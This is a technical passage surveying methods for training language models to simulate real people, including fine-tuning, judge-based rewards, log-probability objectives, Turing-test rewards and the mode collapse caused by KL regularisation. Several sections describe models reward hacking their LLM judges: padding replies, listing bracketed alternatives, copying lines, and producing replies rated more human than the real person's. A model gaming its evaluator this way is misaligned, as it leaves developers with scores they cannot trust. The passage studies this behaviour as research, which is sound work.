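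The loss probably explains some of this. Suppose a commenter writes "honestly not a good idea lol". A model that leaves out "not" reverses the opinion but still gets the other five words right. Learning the commenter's tone helps the model predict nearly every word a little better, while learning their opinion may help with only one or two.

### How one odd line leads to another

Fine-tuning has another weakness, which appears only over many turns. During training, the model always continues a real history, but when it is used, it has to continue a history it generated itself.

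Suppose somebody recorded Marta in her bakery for years and trained a model on the transcripts. The simulated Marta then says that her husband does the accounts. The real Marta never married, so no transcript shows how she would continue after saying this. The most probable continuation is more talk about the husband, and each false statement makes another more likely.

This is called compounding error in robotics, where Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how bad it can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as follows. Let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the imitator's average chance of choosing differently from the person in situations that the person gets into. If J is the expected total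 cost, then

J(imitator) ≤ J(person) + T²ε.

The bound grows with the square of T because one mistake can make all the later steps go wrong too. Suppose the chance of a first mistake is ε at every step and everything after it goes wrong. A first mistake at step 1 then leads to T wrong steps, one at step 2 leads to T − 1, and so on. Multiplying each of these numbers by ε and adding them up gives ε × T(T + 1)/2, which grows with the square of T. The full bound is up to twice as large because it also covers imitators whose mistakes are concentrated at the start.

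Ross and colleagues cite an example in which the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

This is what happens if each mistake reverses all the later answers until another mistake reverses them back, as when somebody loses track of whose turn it is in a two-player game. With an error rate of 1 percent, the numbers are:

| Steps | Mistakes if it always continues a real history | Mistakes in the example | Upper bound on extra cost |
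|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 16 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |

Going from 10 steps to 20 nearly quadruples the mistakes in the example. At 100 steps, the bound is no longer informative, since 100 steps can't contain more than 100 mistakes.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the imitator never recovers. It also assumes that ε is the true error rate in new situations from the person's life, which may be higher than the rate on the training data. The biggest problem for simulated people is that the bound compares each choice with the one the person would make. This suits steering a car around a track, but Marta could answer a customer in dozens of ways. For her, ε would have to mean the chance that the imitator says something she would not say, and nobody can measure this directly.

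The extra cost need not grow with the square of T if the imitator has learned to cope with its own mistakes. It is then at most uTε, where ε is the imitator's error rate in the situations it gets itself into, and u is the most a mistake would add to the total cost if the real person took over immediately afterwards. With u = 3, 40 steps and an error rate of 1 percent, the limit is 1.2 instead of 16. If a single mistake could ruin everything that follows, u would be as large as T and the advantage would disappear.

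Ross and colleagues train such an imitator by letting it act, asking the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached, adding the answers to the data and training again. Their method, DAgger, beat earlier methods in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros. DAgger is hard to apply to chat logs because nobody can ask a WildChat user what they would have said in a conversation they never had. Reinforcement learning also lets a simulated person practise in conversations that its own lines have shaped, but it needs a score in place of the expert's answers.

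### Drivers and pedestrians

Traffic researchers face the same problem in simulations that run at ten steps per second. Developers test self-driving cars on simulated streets, where other road users have to react to the car. Playing back a recording isn't enough, because if the car under test brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the driver behind it will carry on as before and hit it.

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) presents a public contest for simulated road users and defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour. According to *UniMM* (2025), a simulator receives one second of a recorded scene and produces 32 continuations of eight seconds each. Each continuation has 80 steps, enough for compounding errors to matter.

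The 32 simulated continuations can be compared with only one real one. The scoring software therefore uses the simulated ones to estimate how probable each kind of behaviour is, then looks up the probability of the recorded behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes this as the likelihood of the recorded future under the simulated distribution.

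In a simplified example, a simulated pedestrian at the kerb waits in 24 of the 32 continuations and crosses in the other 8. If the real pedestrian crossed, the simulator assigned that outcome a probability of 8/32, or 0.25. A simulator whose pedestrian waited all 32 times would have assigned it a probability of roughly zero, even if most people wait.

The software does this for nine features. Four concern movement, such as speed and acceleration. Three concern other road users, such as collisions and the distance to the nearest object, and two concern the edge of the road. A weighted average gives a realism score between 0 and 1. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a simulator based on driving rules instead of recorded data, scored 0.653 on the 2024 test, so the useful part of the scale is narrower than the full range.

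Predicting the recorded path accurately is a different skill from simulating realistic behavior. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), which describes the winner of the first contest, points out that the entry whose paths were closest to the recorded ones scored lower on realism than some others.

The method is attractive for simulated people in general because it can work with only one recorded reaction per situation. One reaction reveals little about a single situation, but across many situations researchers can see whether the simulated variety resembles the real one. To test simulated shopkeepers, they might need only one real reaction to each of hundreds of different misfortunes, rather than hundreds of people who had all lost a bakery, provided they could decide which features of a reaction to measure.

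The contest's realism score has also been used to compare training by imitation with training by rewards. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), simulated drivers learned by reinforcement learning among copies of themselves. Without human data, they scored 0.68 and were especially unlike people in their speed, acceleration and distance from others. Adding a term that kept their driving close to human data raised the score to 0.725, and more data made little difference. SMART, a model trained by imitation on 52 days of human driving, scored highest, at 0.755, but it collided more often and completed fewer tasks.

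This may be because people rarely come close to crashing, so recordings contain few examples of how they avoid it, while drivers trained by trial and error have had plenty of practice. The comparison doesn't show the effect of adding a reward after imitation, because the reinforcement learning here did not start from the model trained by imitation. Pruksachatkun and colleagues trained their simulated shoppers in that order, and the reward improved only slightly on fine-tuning.

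### Courts, councils and a school board

Conversations among several imitators are a harder test, because no real person is present to bring them back on course. Merrill and Srivastava (2025) simulated public meetings this way in *Point of Order*. Their data was 1.72 million words from Zoom recordings of an appeals court in Washington, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand. Zoom highlights whoever is speaking, so software could read the speaker's name on the screen and attach it to the transcript.

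The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-OSS 120B to produce a given person's next utterance from at most 1,024 tokens of preceding discussion. Some versions also received tags showing what each utterance did, such as proposing a motion. The models were then used to simulate whole meetings, with participants speaking in a fixed order.

To test whether the simulated people stayed recognisable, the researchers trained a classifier on real utterances to tell apart the six to eight regular speakers of each institution. Speaker attribution accuracy is the share of simulated utterances that the classifier assigns to the intended person. Drift is the accuracy in the last tenth of the meeting minus the accuracy in the first tenth. If the classifier recognises a simulated judge in 40 percent of her early utterances and 25 percent of her late ones, her drift is −0.15.

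Merrill and Srivastava compared fine-tuned models with prompted ones in 18 pairings, covering three models at three institutions, with and without tags. Fine-tuning cut the average absolute drift from 0.128 to 0.080 and reduced the drift in 12 of the 18 pairings. The largest improvements were in the court, where the drift of GPT-OSS with tags was −0.448 when it was only prompted and +0.127 after fine-tuning. Llama had hardly drifted when it was only prompted, and without tags its average drift went from −0.04 to −0.09 after fine-tuning.

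Many fine-tuned speakers became more recognisable over time, which is surprising because compounding error should make a simulated judge less so. Merrill and Srivastava suggest that the start of a simulated meeting is unfamiliar to the model because there is almost no discussion to continue from, whereas in training there was. As the transcript grows, the input looks more like the training examples. The limit of 1,024 tokens may also help, since an odd remark soon drops out of the model's input and then has no further effect unless another speaker has taken it up.

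Small drift doesn't mean that the speakers were in character, because a speaker who is barely recognisable at the start can't become much less so. In the best version, fine-tuned Qwen with tags, the classifier recognised the intended person only 33 percent of the time, up from 15 percent with prompting alone, though it also made many mistakes with real utterances. On a looser test, which checked only whether an utterance could pass for the intended person's, fine-tuning did not generally reduce drift.

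Crowdworkers asked to pick out the real meeting from short excerpts were right about 45 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. But each excerpt had only four utterances, too few for errors to build up.

GPT-5 also checked whether the speakers' votes agreed with what they had argued. With tags, fine-tuning lowered the rate of agreement from 89 to 70 percent for GPT-OSS, from 93 to 74 for Llama and from 67 to 59 for Qwen. The evidence is weak, because the rates varied widely between institutions and, without tags, fine-tuning raised the rate for two of the models. Still, it fits what Wu and colleagues found with online comments. A simulated board member can pick up the real one's hesitations and favourite phrases and still vote against the position it argued for.

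## Rewards for resembling a real person

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict every word of the real reply, including words that don't matter to what the person meant. A developer can instead use the same records to reward the model for writing replies that resemble the real ones. Researchers have defined resemblance in several ways, from how much content the replies share to whether the model's reply could pass for the person's, and they disagree about which definition makes the best reward.

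### Matching the content

Wang and colleagues, in their work on Turing rewards, trained one simulator with a content score adapted from Wu and colleagues. An LLM judge picks out one to three key points in the real reply and rates from 0 to 1 how well the simulated reply expresses each. The score is

max(0, min(1, C − P)),

where C is the average of these ratings and P, also between 0 and 1, is a penalty for unsupported or irrelevant additions.

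Suppose that in a recording, a customer asks the real Marta whether she would open a second shop, and she says, "No. Who'd get up for it?" The judge finds two key points, that she refuses and that nobody could do the early mornings. The simulated Marta says, "No, I couldn't afford it." She gets 1 for the refusal and 0 for the reason, so C is 0.5. If the judge deducts 0.2 for the invented reason, the score is 0.3.

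Now suppose she had answered, "Where?" The score would be close to 0, although the real Marta might easily have said this on another day. A person could say many things in the same situation, and the record contains only one of them.

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) found that training a model on a judge's scores raised those scores but made the model's replies do worse in human comparisons. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations that people wrote for research. The judge, another copy of the same small model, gave each reply up to 1 point for having the same meaning as the real one and up to 1 for including all its relevant information. The average reward rose to about 1.4 during training, and to about 1.8 when the model reasoned in writing before it replied. Two annotators then compared the models' replies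 with the real ones in 100 conversations. The untrained model had a win rate of 36.5 percent, while the models trained on the judge's scores won none of their comparisons.

These models had learned to write long, overly accommodating replies full of reassurance and needless questions. Some put several alternative replies in brackets, which made them more likely to cover the real reply's content. Others repeated recent lines word for word. The researchers filtered out the simplest tricks and tried rewarding suitable length, but the model learned new ones. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training.

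The reward also left out style. Gandhi and colleagues had considered scoring it, but even Opus 4.5's style ratings correlated only weakly with people's (0.35, compared with above 0.5 for the two qualities they kept). A reply with the right content could therefore score well even if nobody would phrase it that way.

### Predicting the reply after a thought

Gandhi and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no judge. The model first writes a private thought about the conversation. The reward for the thought is the log-probability that the model then gives to the real person's reply.

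If x is the conversation, z a thought and y the real reply, the probability of the reply is

p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) × p(y|x, z), summed over all possible thoughts z.

The researchers cannot sum over all possible thoughts, so they sample some and maximise the average of log p(y|x, z). An average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so this quantity is a lower bound on log p(y|x).

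For example, a customer asks whether Marta will open on Sundays, and the real Marta says, "No." Half the time, the model generates the thought that she hates crowds and then gives "No" a probability of 40 percent. The other half, it generates the thought that she needs the money and then gives "No" 10 percent. The overall probability of "No" is 25 percent, and the natural logarithm of that is −1.39. The average of the two separate logarithms is a little lower, at −1.61.

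Training makes "No" more probable after either thought, much as ordinary fine-tuning would. It also makes a thought more probable if the real reply was more probable after it than after the other thoughts. The logarithm for the thought about crowds is 0.69 above the average, so the model will write that thought more often. In the experiment, the model wrote 16 thoughts for each conversation.

Log-probability also rewards a model for matching how often people react in each way. Suppose Marta refuses such requests 70 percent of the time and says "maybe" the other 30 percent. Under a content score that gives 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, a model that always refuses averages 0.7, while one that copies her proportions averages only 0.58 (0.7² + 0.3²). Under log-probability, the model that assigns 70 percent to refusing and 30 percent to "maybe" gets the best average. If the model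 generates thoughts before the answer, this works only when the thoughts leave the answer open. A thought that commits Marta to refusing makes "maybe" almost impossible, so the model gets a very low score when "maybe" is the recorded answer.

The average log-probability of the real replies was −3.56 for the untrained model, −1.72 after ordinary fine-tuning and −1.24 after training with thoughts. If these are averages per token, the perplexity fell from about 35 to 5.6 and then 3.5. The models trained on the judge's scores averaged −4.4 without reasoning and −10.2 with it, and the annotators also rejected their replies. The low values alone wouldn't prove that the replies were bad, because a model that always gives the same excellent reply assigns a low probability to any other.

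The benefit of thinking is less certain than that of log-probability. The model with thoughts won 49.75 percent of comparisons with the real replies, and ordinary fine-tuning won 47.25 percent. With two annotators and 100 conversations, the difference is five judgements in 200. The annotators also chose replies by how natural and appropriate they were, so the result concerns believability more than fidelity.

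Gandhi and colleagues support their case with examples. In one, a mother talks to her sick child. The model with thoughts has her stay at home and call the doctor, while the fine-tuned model has her suggest that the child go to the doctor. In another, someone's cat has run away, and the model with thoughts replies that it has a cat too and that she is very cute. Gandhi and colleagues count this reply as empathy, though the owner of the missing cat might not find it empathetic.

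### Scoring stance and emotion separately

A single similarity score doesn't show which parts of a reply need to change. Suppose a customer suggests that Marta accept cards, and the real Marta says, "Not while I'm alive." She refuses, she is irritated, and she makes a dry joke instead of giving a reason. The simulated reply "I'd rather not, the fees are too high" gets the refusal right, and "Oh, if I must" gets the irritation right. If both receive 0.3, training can't separate the good part of each reply from the bad.

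HumanLM, a simulator that Wu and colleagues built from Qwen3 8B, also learns to describe the state behind the reply in six dimensions: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and communication. Communication includes whether the person is direct and gives reasons.

In each training batch, the software picks a dimension at random and the model writes several descriptions of the person's state on that dimension, such as "annoyed by the suggestion". GPT-5-mini compares them with the real reply and scores each from 0 to 1. It scores them side by side because it might otherwise give full marks to both a vague description and a precise one. The model also writes whole replies, which GPT-5-mini scores for overall similarity. After training, the model reasons about the person's state before it replies.

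The researchers tested it on Humanual, a benchmark they assembled from 216,000 public responses by 26,000 people. It contains comments on BBC and CNN videos, Amazon book reviews, opinions on Reddit about personal problems, reactions to political blogs, chats with AI assistants, and emails from the energy company Enron. Except in the chats, the software usually gets a profile of each person based on up to 20 of their earliest responses, and the test situations come later than those used for training.

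HumanLM's replies averaged 13.2 out of 100 for similarity to real people's replies, as judged by Claude Haiku 4.5. The same base model averaged 10.4 when it was trained with reasoning but rewarded only for overall similarity, without separate scores for states. This is good evidence that the separate scores help. The low totals are harder to interpret, because people wouldn't perfectly match their own replies on a second attempt either.

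A study with 111 people tested fidelity more directly. Each participant answered questions for a profile, wrote a reply to a Reddit post, and then rated three simulated versions of their reply for similarity. HumanLM's version got the highest rating from 41.4 percent of them. The untrained model with reasoning won 30.6 percent and the model trained only on overall similarity won 27.9 percent. On the benchmark, that training had raised the judge's average from 8.4 to 10.4, but the participants saw no improvement. (The paper gives two figures, 55.9 and 68.6 percent, for the share of participants who found HumanLM's reply at least mostly similar to their own.)

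The method's weakness is that the judge has to infer the person's state from their words. When the real Marta hears about the fire and says, "Thank you for telling me. Good night," the judge may infer that she is calm and grateful. The simulated Marta would then learn to be calm when the real one was too shocked to say more. The version of HumanLM trained on Reddit opinions also came last in Zhou and colleagues' comparison of simulators with real customers.

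### A Turing test as a reward

A machine passes the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950 if an evaluator can't tell its answers from a person's. Wang and colleagues turned this into a reward, which they call Turing-RL. The simulated reply has to be one that the person could have given, but it doesn't have to match what they said.

They first fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on real replies, each with a reasoning trace that another copy of the model had written for it. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning with GRPO, using four candidate replies for each situation. The judge, the much larger Qwen3.5 397B, receives some of the person's earlier conversations, the current one, and two possible next replies in random order. One is real and the other simulated. The judge rates from 1 to 7 which of them the person wrote. If s is the rating, the reward is

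(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

| Rating s | Meaning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person definitely wrote the real reply | 0 |
| 4 | The judge cannot tell | 0.50 |
| 5 | The person more likely wrote the simulated reply | 0.67 |
| 7 | The person definitely wrote the simulated reply | 0.67 |

Without the cap at 5, a rating of 7 would earn a reward of 1. Wang and colleagues added the cap because, in preliminary runs, the model learned to write replies that the judge rated far more human than the person's own. A real person can't be less human than an imitation, so such a rating suggests that the model has found a weakness in the judge. The cap leaves some incentive to exploit that weakness, because a rating of 5 still earns more than a 4. With a cap at 4, the reward would have stopped rising as soon as the judge couldn't tell the replies apart.

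The judge rates each reply by a fixed procedure. It gives up to 1 point for reacting to a plausible part of the conversation, up to 1 for pursuing a goal the person might have, and up to 1 for style and length. It then deducts points for copied text, for speaking from the wrong role, for attacking claims nobody made, and for sounding like an assistant. The rating depends on the difference between the points given and the points deducted. If the two totals are less than 0.25 apart, for example, the rating is 4.

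In one training example, a user asked where rain comes from, and the assistant explained it and offered to say more about the water cycle. The real user then asked whether rain was safe to drink, while the simulated user asked, "What is the water cycle?" The judge gave the real reply 2.8 points and the simulated one 2.0, which meant a rating of 3 and a reward of 0.33.

The simulated question got slightly more points for fitting the conversation. It lost mainly on style, with 0.3 against 1.0. The judge's explanation was that this user consistently writes in lower case and often leaves out question marks, but five of the user's seven earlier messages begin with a capital letter and six end with a question mark. If the simulated question had been in lower case, without a question mark, and had got 0.9 for style, the rating would have been 4. The model can therefore get a higher reward by adopting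 habits that the person mostly doesn't have.

A separate penalty applies if the reply is much longer or shorter than the real one. In chats, a reply between 0.6 and 1.4 times as long as the real one has no penalty, while one 2.1 times as long loses 0.1. This prevents the model from earning rewards by writing at length, the most obvious exploit in the experiment by Gandhi and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues used two datasets. The first, PRISM, contains chats with AI assistants. They took 1,288 people from it and kept 128 of them for testing. The second contains Reddit discussions by 1,282 people, and they kept 102 people and two whole forums for testing.

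They then asked 360 people to read a user's history and choose which of two replies the user had written. Each simulator faced 600 of these judgements in each setting, six for each of 100 users. The figures show how often participants chose the simulated reply:

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% | 41% |
| Fine-tuning, then content reward | 50% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning, then Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

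The margins of error are about five or six points. In chats, the Turing reward was significantly better than either alternative. On Reddit, it was significantly better than fine-tuning alone but no better than the content reward.

### More convincing than the real user

If a simulator's replies were indistinguishable from a person's, participants would pick them as the human ones half the time. They did so 57 percent of the time, which suggests that they could tell the replies apart to some extent but misjudged which were human. Always picking the reply that seemed less human would have been right more often than not.

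The 57 percent result is a success if the aim is believability, but a cause for concern if the aim is fidelity, because the simulated users apparently fit people's idea of a user better than real users do. Wang and colleagues capped the reward because they considered such a result undesirable, yet they present it as Turing-RL's best.

One possible cause is that the simulated person's replies have lost variety. Suppose the real Marta gives an ordinary short answer nine times out of ten and makes an odd joke the tenth time, while the simulated Marta always gives the short answer. When both answers are short, participants choose the simulated one half the time. When the real Marta jokes, they choose the simulated answer 90 percent of the time because the joke seems unlike her. The simulated Marta then wins 54 percent of the time overall (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 90) because she never jokes. Nobody has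 shown that this happened with Turing-RL, but the reward would not prevent it, since the judge compares one pair of replies at a time.

A score of 50 percent doesn't prove that two sources are identical, since participants who barely read the history would also score 50. For Reddit, participants had to read about 1,700 words per user, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually picked out the real reply at least as well as they did. The researchers treat the human results as confirming only the broad trend.

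Wang and colleagues conclude that a reply can match the content of a real person's reply without seeming human. When Sonnet 4.6 judged the replies, the content reward improved similarity but hardly made them seem more human. GPT-5's long replies on Reddit also covered many of the real users' points but sounded like an assistant's. The Turing reward made replies seem more human while matching content about as well as the content reward did.

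The human results support this for chats but not for Reddit, where adding the content reward raised the rate from 41 to 52 percent. Getting the content right may matter more when the reply is an opinion about a news story than when it is the next question in a chat.

A simulator can also seem like the person while rarely saying what the person said. One version of the Turing-trained simulator averaged 4.26 on the 7-point scale in chats, slightly on the human side of "cannot tell", but scored only 4.7 out of 100 for similarity. In chats about tasks such as booking a ride, where there are fewer sensible things to say next, the simulator scored 31.9 for similarity, although it had no training on such chats.

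When the researchers gave the simulator only a short persona summarising the user's habits, its replies seemed about as human as before but matched the content of the user's real messages less closely. A few stylistic habits can apparently make a reply pass for someone's, but predicting what that person would say takes more knowledge of them. The habits may be enough for testing whether a chatbot copes with lower-case messages, but a researcher who wants to know what Marta would do about the shop needs the content of the replies to be accurate too.

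### Judges against log-probability

Gandhi and colleagues found log-probability far better than a judge's scores. Wang and colleagues found the opposite when they compared their two judge-based rewards with a version of the log-probability method. The experiments differed in several ways that matter:

| | Gandhi and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model being trained | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen3 8B |
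| Training before the judge's rewards | None on real replies | Fine-tuning on real replies |
| Judge in training | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen3.5 397B |
| Information about the speaker | Current conversation | Also earlier conversations and a persona |
| What log-probability training improves | Thoughts and replies | Thoughts only |
| Human test of the log-probability version | Yes | No |

Gandhi and colleagues tested the judge-based method under poor conditions. Their judge was small and scored only content, and their model started with an assistant's habits, so training could reinforce long, helpful replies from the start. Wang and colleagues started with a model that already wrote like a user, and they used a much stronger judge with rules against the usual ways of gaming the score.

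Wang and colleagues also used an incomplete version of the log-probability method. The original objective trains the model to give the real reply a higher probability after each thought, and it rewards the thoughts that make that reply most likely. They dropped the first part because training was more stable without it. The model could still learn better thoughts, but it was no longer trained directly on how the person would put them into words.

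They also left this version out of the human test because it had done badly with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Sonnet applied nearly the same criteria as the judge used in training, so its scores favour the model trained to meet those criteria.

The results are compatible because a weak judge that checks only content can ruin a simulator, while a strong one can improve a simulator that has already learned from real replies. Neither team compared a strong judge with the complete log-probability method, so it is unclear which is better. The judge-based method also becomes riskier with more training, since the model has more chances to find replies that the judge overrates.

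### Explaining what was wrong

A low score doesn't say whether a simulated customer was too polite or too well informed. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, let the judge explain the score as well. Their method, DITTO, repeats the following steps:

1. The model makes a first attempt.
2. The judge scores it and writes feedback, such as that a shy baker wouldn't be so effusive about a compliment.
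3. The model makes a second attempt with the feedback in its prompt, and the judge scores that too.
4. GRPO compares all the first and second attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more probable.

The last step of training treats the second attempt as if the model had written it without feedback. Suppose two first attempts score 0.3 and 0.4, and the corrected versions score 0.8 and 0.7. The average is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.206, so the corrected versions have advantages of about 1.21 and 0.73, and the model learns to write such replies at the first attempt. A second part of the training compares the corrected versions only with one another, which teaches the model to make better use of feedback, although it no longer needs feedback after training.

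The researchers tested DITTO on SOUL, a set of ten tasks. Some involve playing people, while three are puzzles about who knows or believes what. All the trained versions started from Qwen3-VL 8B, and higher scores are better:

| Task | Untrained | Score only | With feedback | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a user's side of a conversation | 0.547 | 0.683 | 0.713 | 0.536 |
| Write a single message as a user | 0.469 | 0.863 | 0.930 | 0.575 |
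| Pick the reply that fits a given person | 0.430 | 0.470 | 0.610 | 0.640 |
| Pick the wrong answer a pupil would give | 0.460 | 0.580 | 0.560 | 0.570 |
| Play a character from a novel | 0.435 | 0.541 | 0.512 | 0.659 |
| Pursue a private goal in conversation | 0.277 | 0.423 | 0.470 | 0.300 |
| Average of all ten tasks | 0.533 | 0.678 | 0.726 | 0.663 |

Training with feedback gave the best average, but about three quarters of the improvement over the untrained model came from ordinary training on scores. Feedback helped most with picking a reply that fits a given person. It did not help with the pupil's mistakes or with playing characters from novels, but it did help with the separate task of predicting such characters' decisions (0.800 against 0.690 with scores only). The researchers tested each of the ten tasks on only about 100 examples, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

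GPT-5-nano was the judge for most tasks. The trained model beat GPT-5-nano on nine of the ten tasks, so it did more than copy the judge's ability. However, GPT-5-nano also wrote the feedback and helped score some of the final tests, which may have inflated those results.

Written feedback also made the model better at keeping secrets. In the task about private goals, two simulated people each know things they shouldn't reveal. Training on a single score made the model worse at withholding them, probably because one point lost for a leaked secret hardly affects a total made up of several qualities. Written feedback can describe the specific leak. The same approach might help stop a simulated patient from telling her whole history in the first minute.

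But the feedback can push the model to behave in ways that real people don't. In one example, a seller has to get at least $17.30 from a buyer called Samuel, who offers less and refuses every complicated arrangement. Early in training, the judge criticised the seller for dismissing Samuel rudely and for missing ways to reach a deal. A hundred training steps later, the seller was friendlier and proposed cleverer terms. The relationship score had risen from −1 to 1 and the goal score from 1 to 3, while the believability score was still 7.

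The simulated seller had become a better negotiator without becoming more believable. Plenty of real sellers lose their temper over two dollars and fail to make the sale. Feedback that corrects this behaviour trains the model to negotiate more skilfully than many of the people it is supposed to play.

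## What strong optimisation does to a simulated person

A simulated person can score well and still be inauthentic in three ways. First, a judge may overrate certain replies, so the model learns to write them. The models trained by Gandhi and colleagues, for example, listed alternative answers in brackets. Second, the score may measure something other than authenticity. The simulated seller trained by Sun and colleagues became a better negotiator because good deals earned points. Third, even if a judge scores every reply sensibly for authenticity, training can remove reactions that the person really has. This loss of variety is the hardest to notice because each remaining reply looks right. A short calculation shows why the loss happens.

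### How the best reaction displaces the others

Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, partly so that the model goes on writing normal sentences while its score rises. Let p₀(y) be the probability of a reaction y before training, p(y) its probability afterwards and r(y) its reward. Training then maximises

Σ p(y) × r(y) − β × Σ p(y) × ln(p(y)/p₀(y)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model from the old one, and β sets how heavily it counts. Three steps lead to the best p:

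1. Move a tiny amount of probability, δ, from anger to resignation. The average reward changes by δ times the difference between their rewards. The penalty changes by δβ times the difference between their values of ln(p/p₀).
2. At the optimum, no such move helps, so the two changes must be equal. This means that r(y) − β × ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) has the same value, c, for every reaction.
3. Solving for p gives p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) × exp(−c/β). The last factor is the same for all reactions and only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

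The new probability is therefore proportional to the old probability times exp(r/β).

Suppose a simulated patient hears that the hospital has postponed her operation. Before training, she reacts with resignation in 50 percent of conversations, anger in 30 percent and cheer, left over from the assistant persona, in 20 percent. A judge scores every resigned reply 0.9, every angry one 0.8 and every cheerful one 0.2.

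| β | Resignation | Anger | Cheer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 62.9% | 30.9% | 6.2% |
| 0.2 | 72.7% | 26.4% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 81.9% | 18.1% | 0.03% |
| 0.05 | 92.5% | 7.5% | almost 0 |
| 0.01 | 99.997% | 0.003% | almost 0 |

The judge ranks the reactions sensibly, and training does remove the cheer. But if the real patient is never cheerful and gets angry three times for every five times she is resigned, anger should make up 37.5 percent of her reactions. No value of β produces this. Anger never rises above about 31 percent, and by the time the cheer has practically gone, much of the anger has gone too. A researcher who ran a thousand conversations at β = 0.05 would conclude that she seldom gets angry. (Digital twins also tend to vary less than the people they copy.)

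GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the model becomes narrow even with unlimited computing power and perfect training, because a narrow model is the correct solution to the problem the developer set. They describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. At that value, a difference of 0.1 in reward makes one reaction more than 10⁴³ times as probable as another that was equally likely before training.

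The penalty keeps every probability above zero, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that it prevents collapse. But a probability above zero can still be too small to matter for a simulated person. At β = 0.01, the patient would get angry about three times in 100,000 conversations.

Reward models trained on people's comparisons can produce much larger gaps than 0.1. A gap of 0.85, for example, corresponds to seven raters in ten preferring one reply to the other. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the trained model would choose the preferred reply seven times in ten, as the raters did. With β = 0.1, it would choose that reply about 4,800 times as often as the other.

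GRPO, the method used to train several of the simulators described above, widens small gaps between rewards further. It divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which is well below 1 when all rewards lie between 0 and 1. A group with two rewards of 0.9 and two of 0.8 therefore gives the same advantages as a group with two of 0.9 and two of 0.1.

Reactions with equal rewards, however, keep their original proportions at any value of β, as GX-Chen and colleagues also show. If the judge gave both resignation and anger 0.9, training at β = 0.1 would leave the patient resigned in 62.5 percent of conversations and angry in 37.5 percent, as she should be. So a judge that only passes or fails each reply has an advantage over one that grades it. But equal rewards also preserve the starting model's mistakes. If post-training has made the model so polite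 that the patient gets angry only 3 percent of the time, passing both angry and resigned replies will not make anger more common relative to resignation.

### A preference for familiar text

Raters may also narrow a model's replies by preferring text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and relate it to findings in psychology, such as that people come to like things they have often seen. They describe the reward that a model learns from raters as

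r(y) = r_true(y) + α × ln p₀(y) + ε.

Here r_true is the actual quality of the reply, and p₀ is its probability under a base model, which stands for how familiar the text is. The weight α measures the bias, and ε is noise that is the same for all replies to a prompt. Putting this reward into the optimum above makes the new probability proportional to

p₀(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

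Whenever α is above 0, γ is above 1, and common replies gain probability at the expense of rare ones, even if all are equally good. Suppose a base model has simulated shopkeepers react to a fire with a practical question 70 percent of the time, brief thanks 27 percent and a dry joke 3 percent, and that these are the right proportions. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and squaring the probabilities and rescaling them raises the question to 87 percent and lowers the thanks to 13 percent and the joke to 0.16 percent, or about one shopkeeper in 600.

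To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of assistant answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to rate the answer that was more probable under a base model as more helpful, and the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 for two base models. An answer's odds of getting the better rating rose by 42 to 47 percent for each standard deviation by which it was more typical than the other.

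This is good evidence that ratings and familiarity are correlated, but equally correct answers can differ in other ways, such as clarity, which may make an answer both more helpful and more probable. The estimates also don't show how large γ is in practice, because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply.

Typicality bias can't be the whole explanation either. Zhang and colleagues measured how much poems varied at each stage of training for Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released the intermediate versions. The diversity score was 45.4 percent for the base model, 20.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 percent after training on preferences. More than two thirds of the drop in diversity came before preference training began.

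### Asking for a distribution

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, Verbalized Sampling, that needs no training. A model asked for one joke about coffee tends to give the most typical joke. They instead ask the model for several replies, each with a probability, and software then picks one. They reason that the most typical response to a request for several replies is itself a varied set.

Verbalized Sampling was tested on simulated people deciding how much to give to charity. The data came from conversations in which one participant tried to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. Language models played the person being persuaded, each using the persona of a real participant, and a model based on GPT-4.1 played the persuader. With Verbalized Sampling, the models proposed several replies at every turn.

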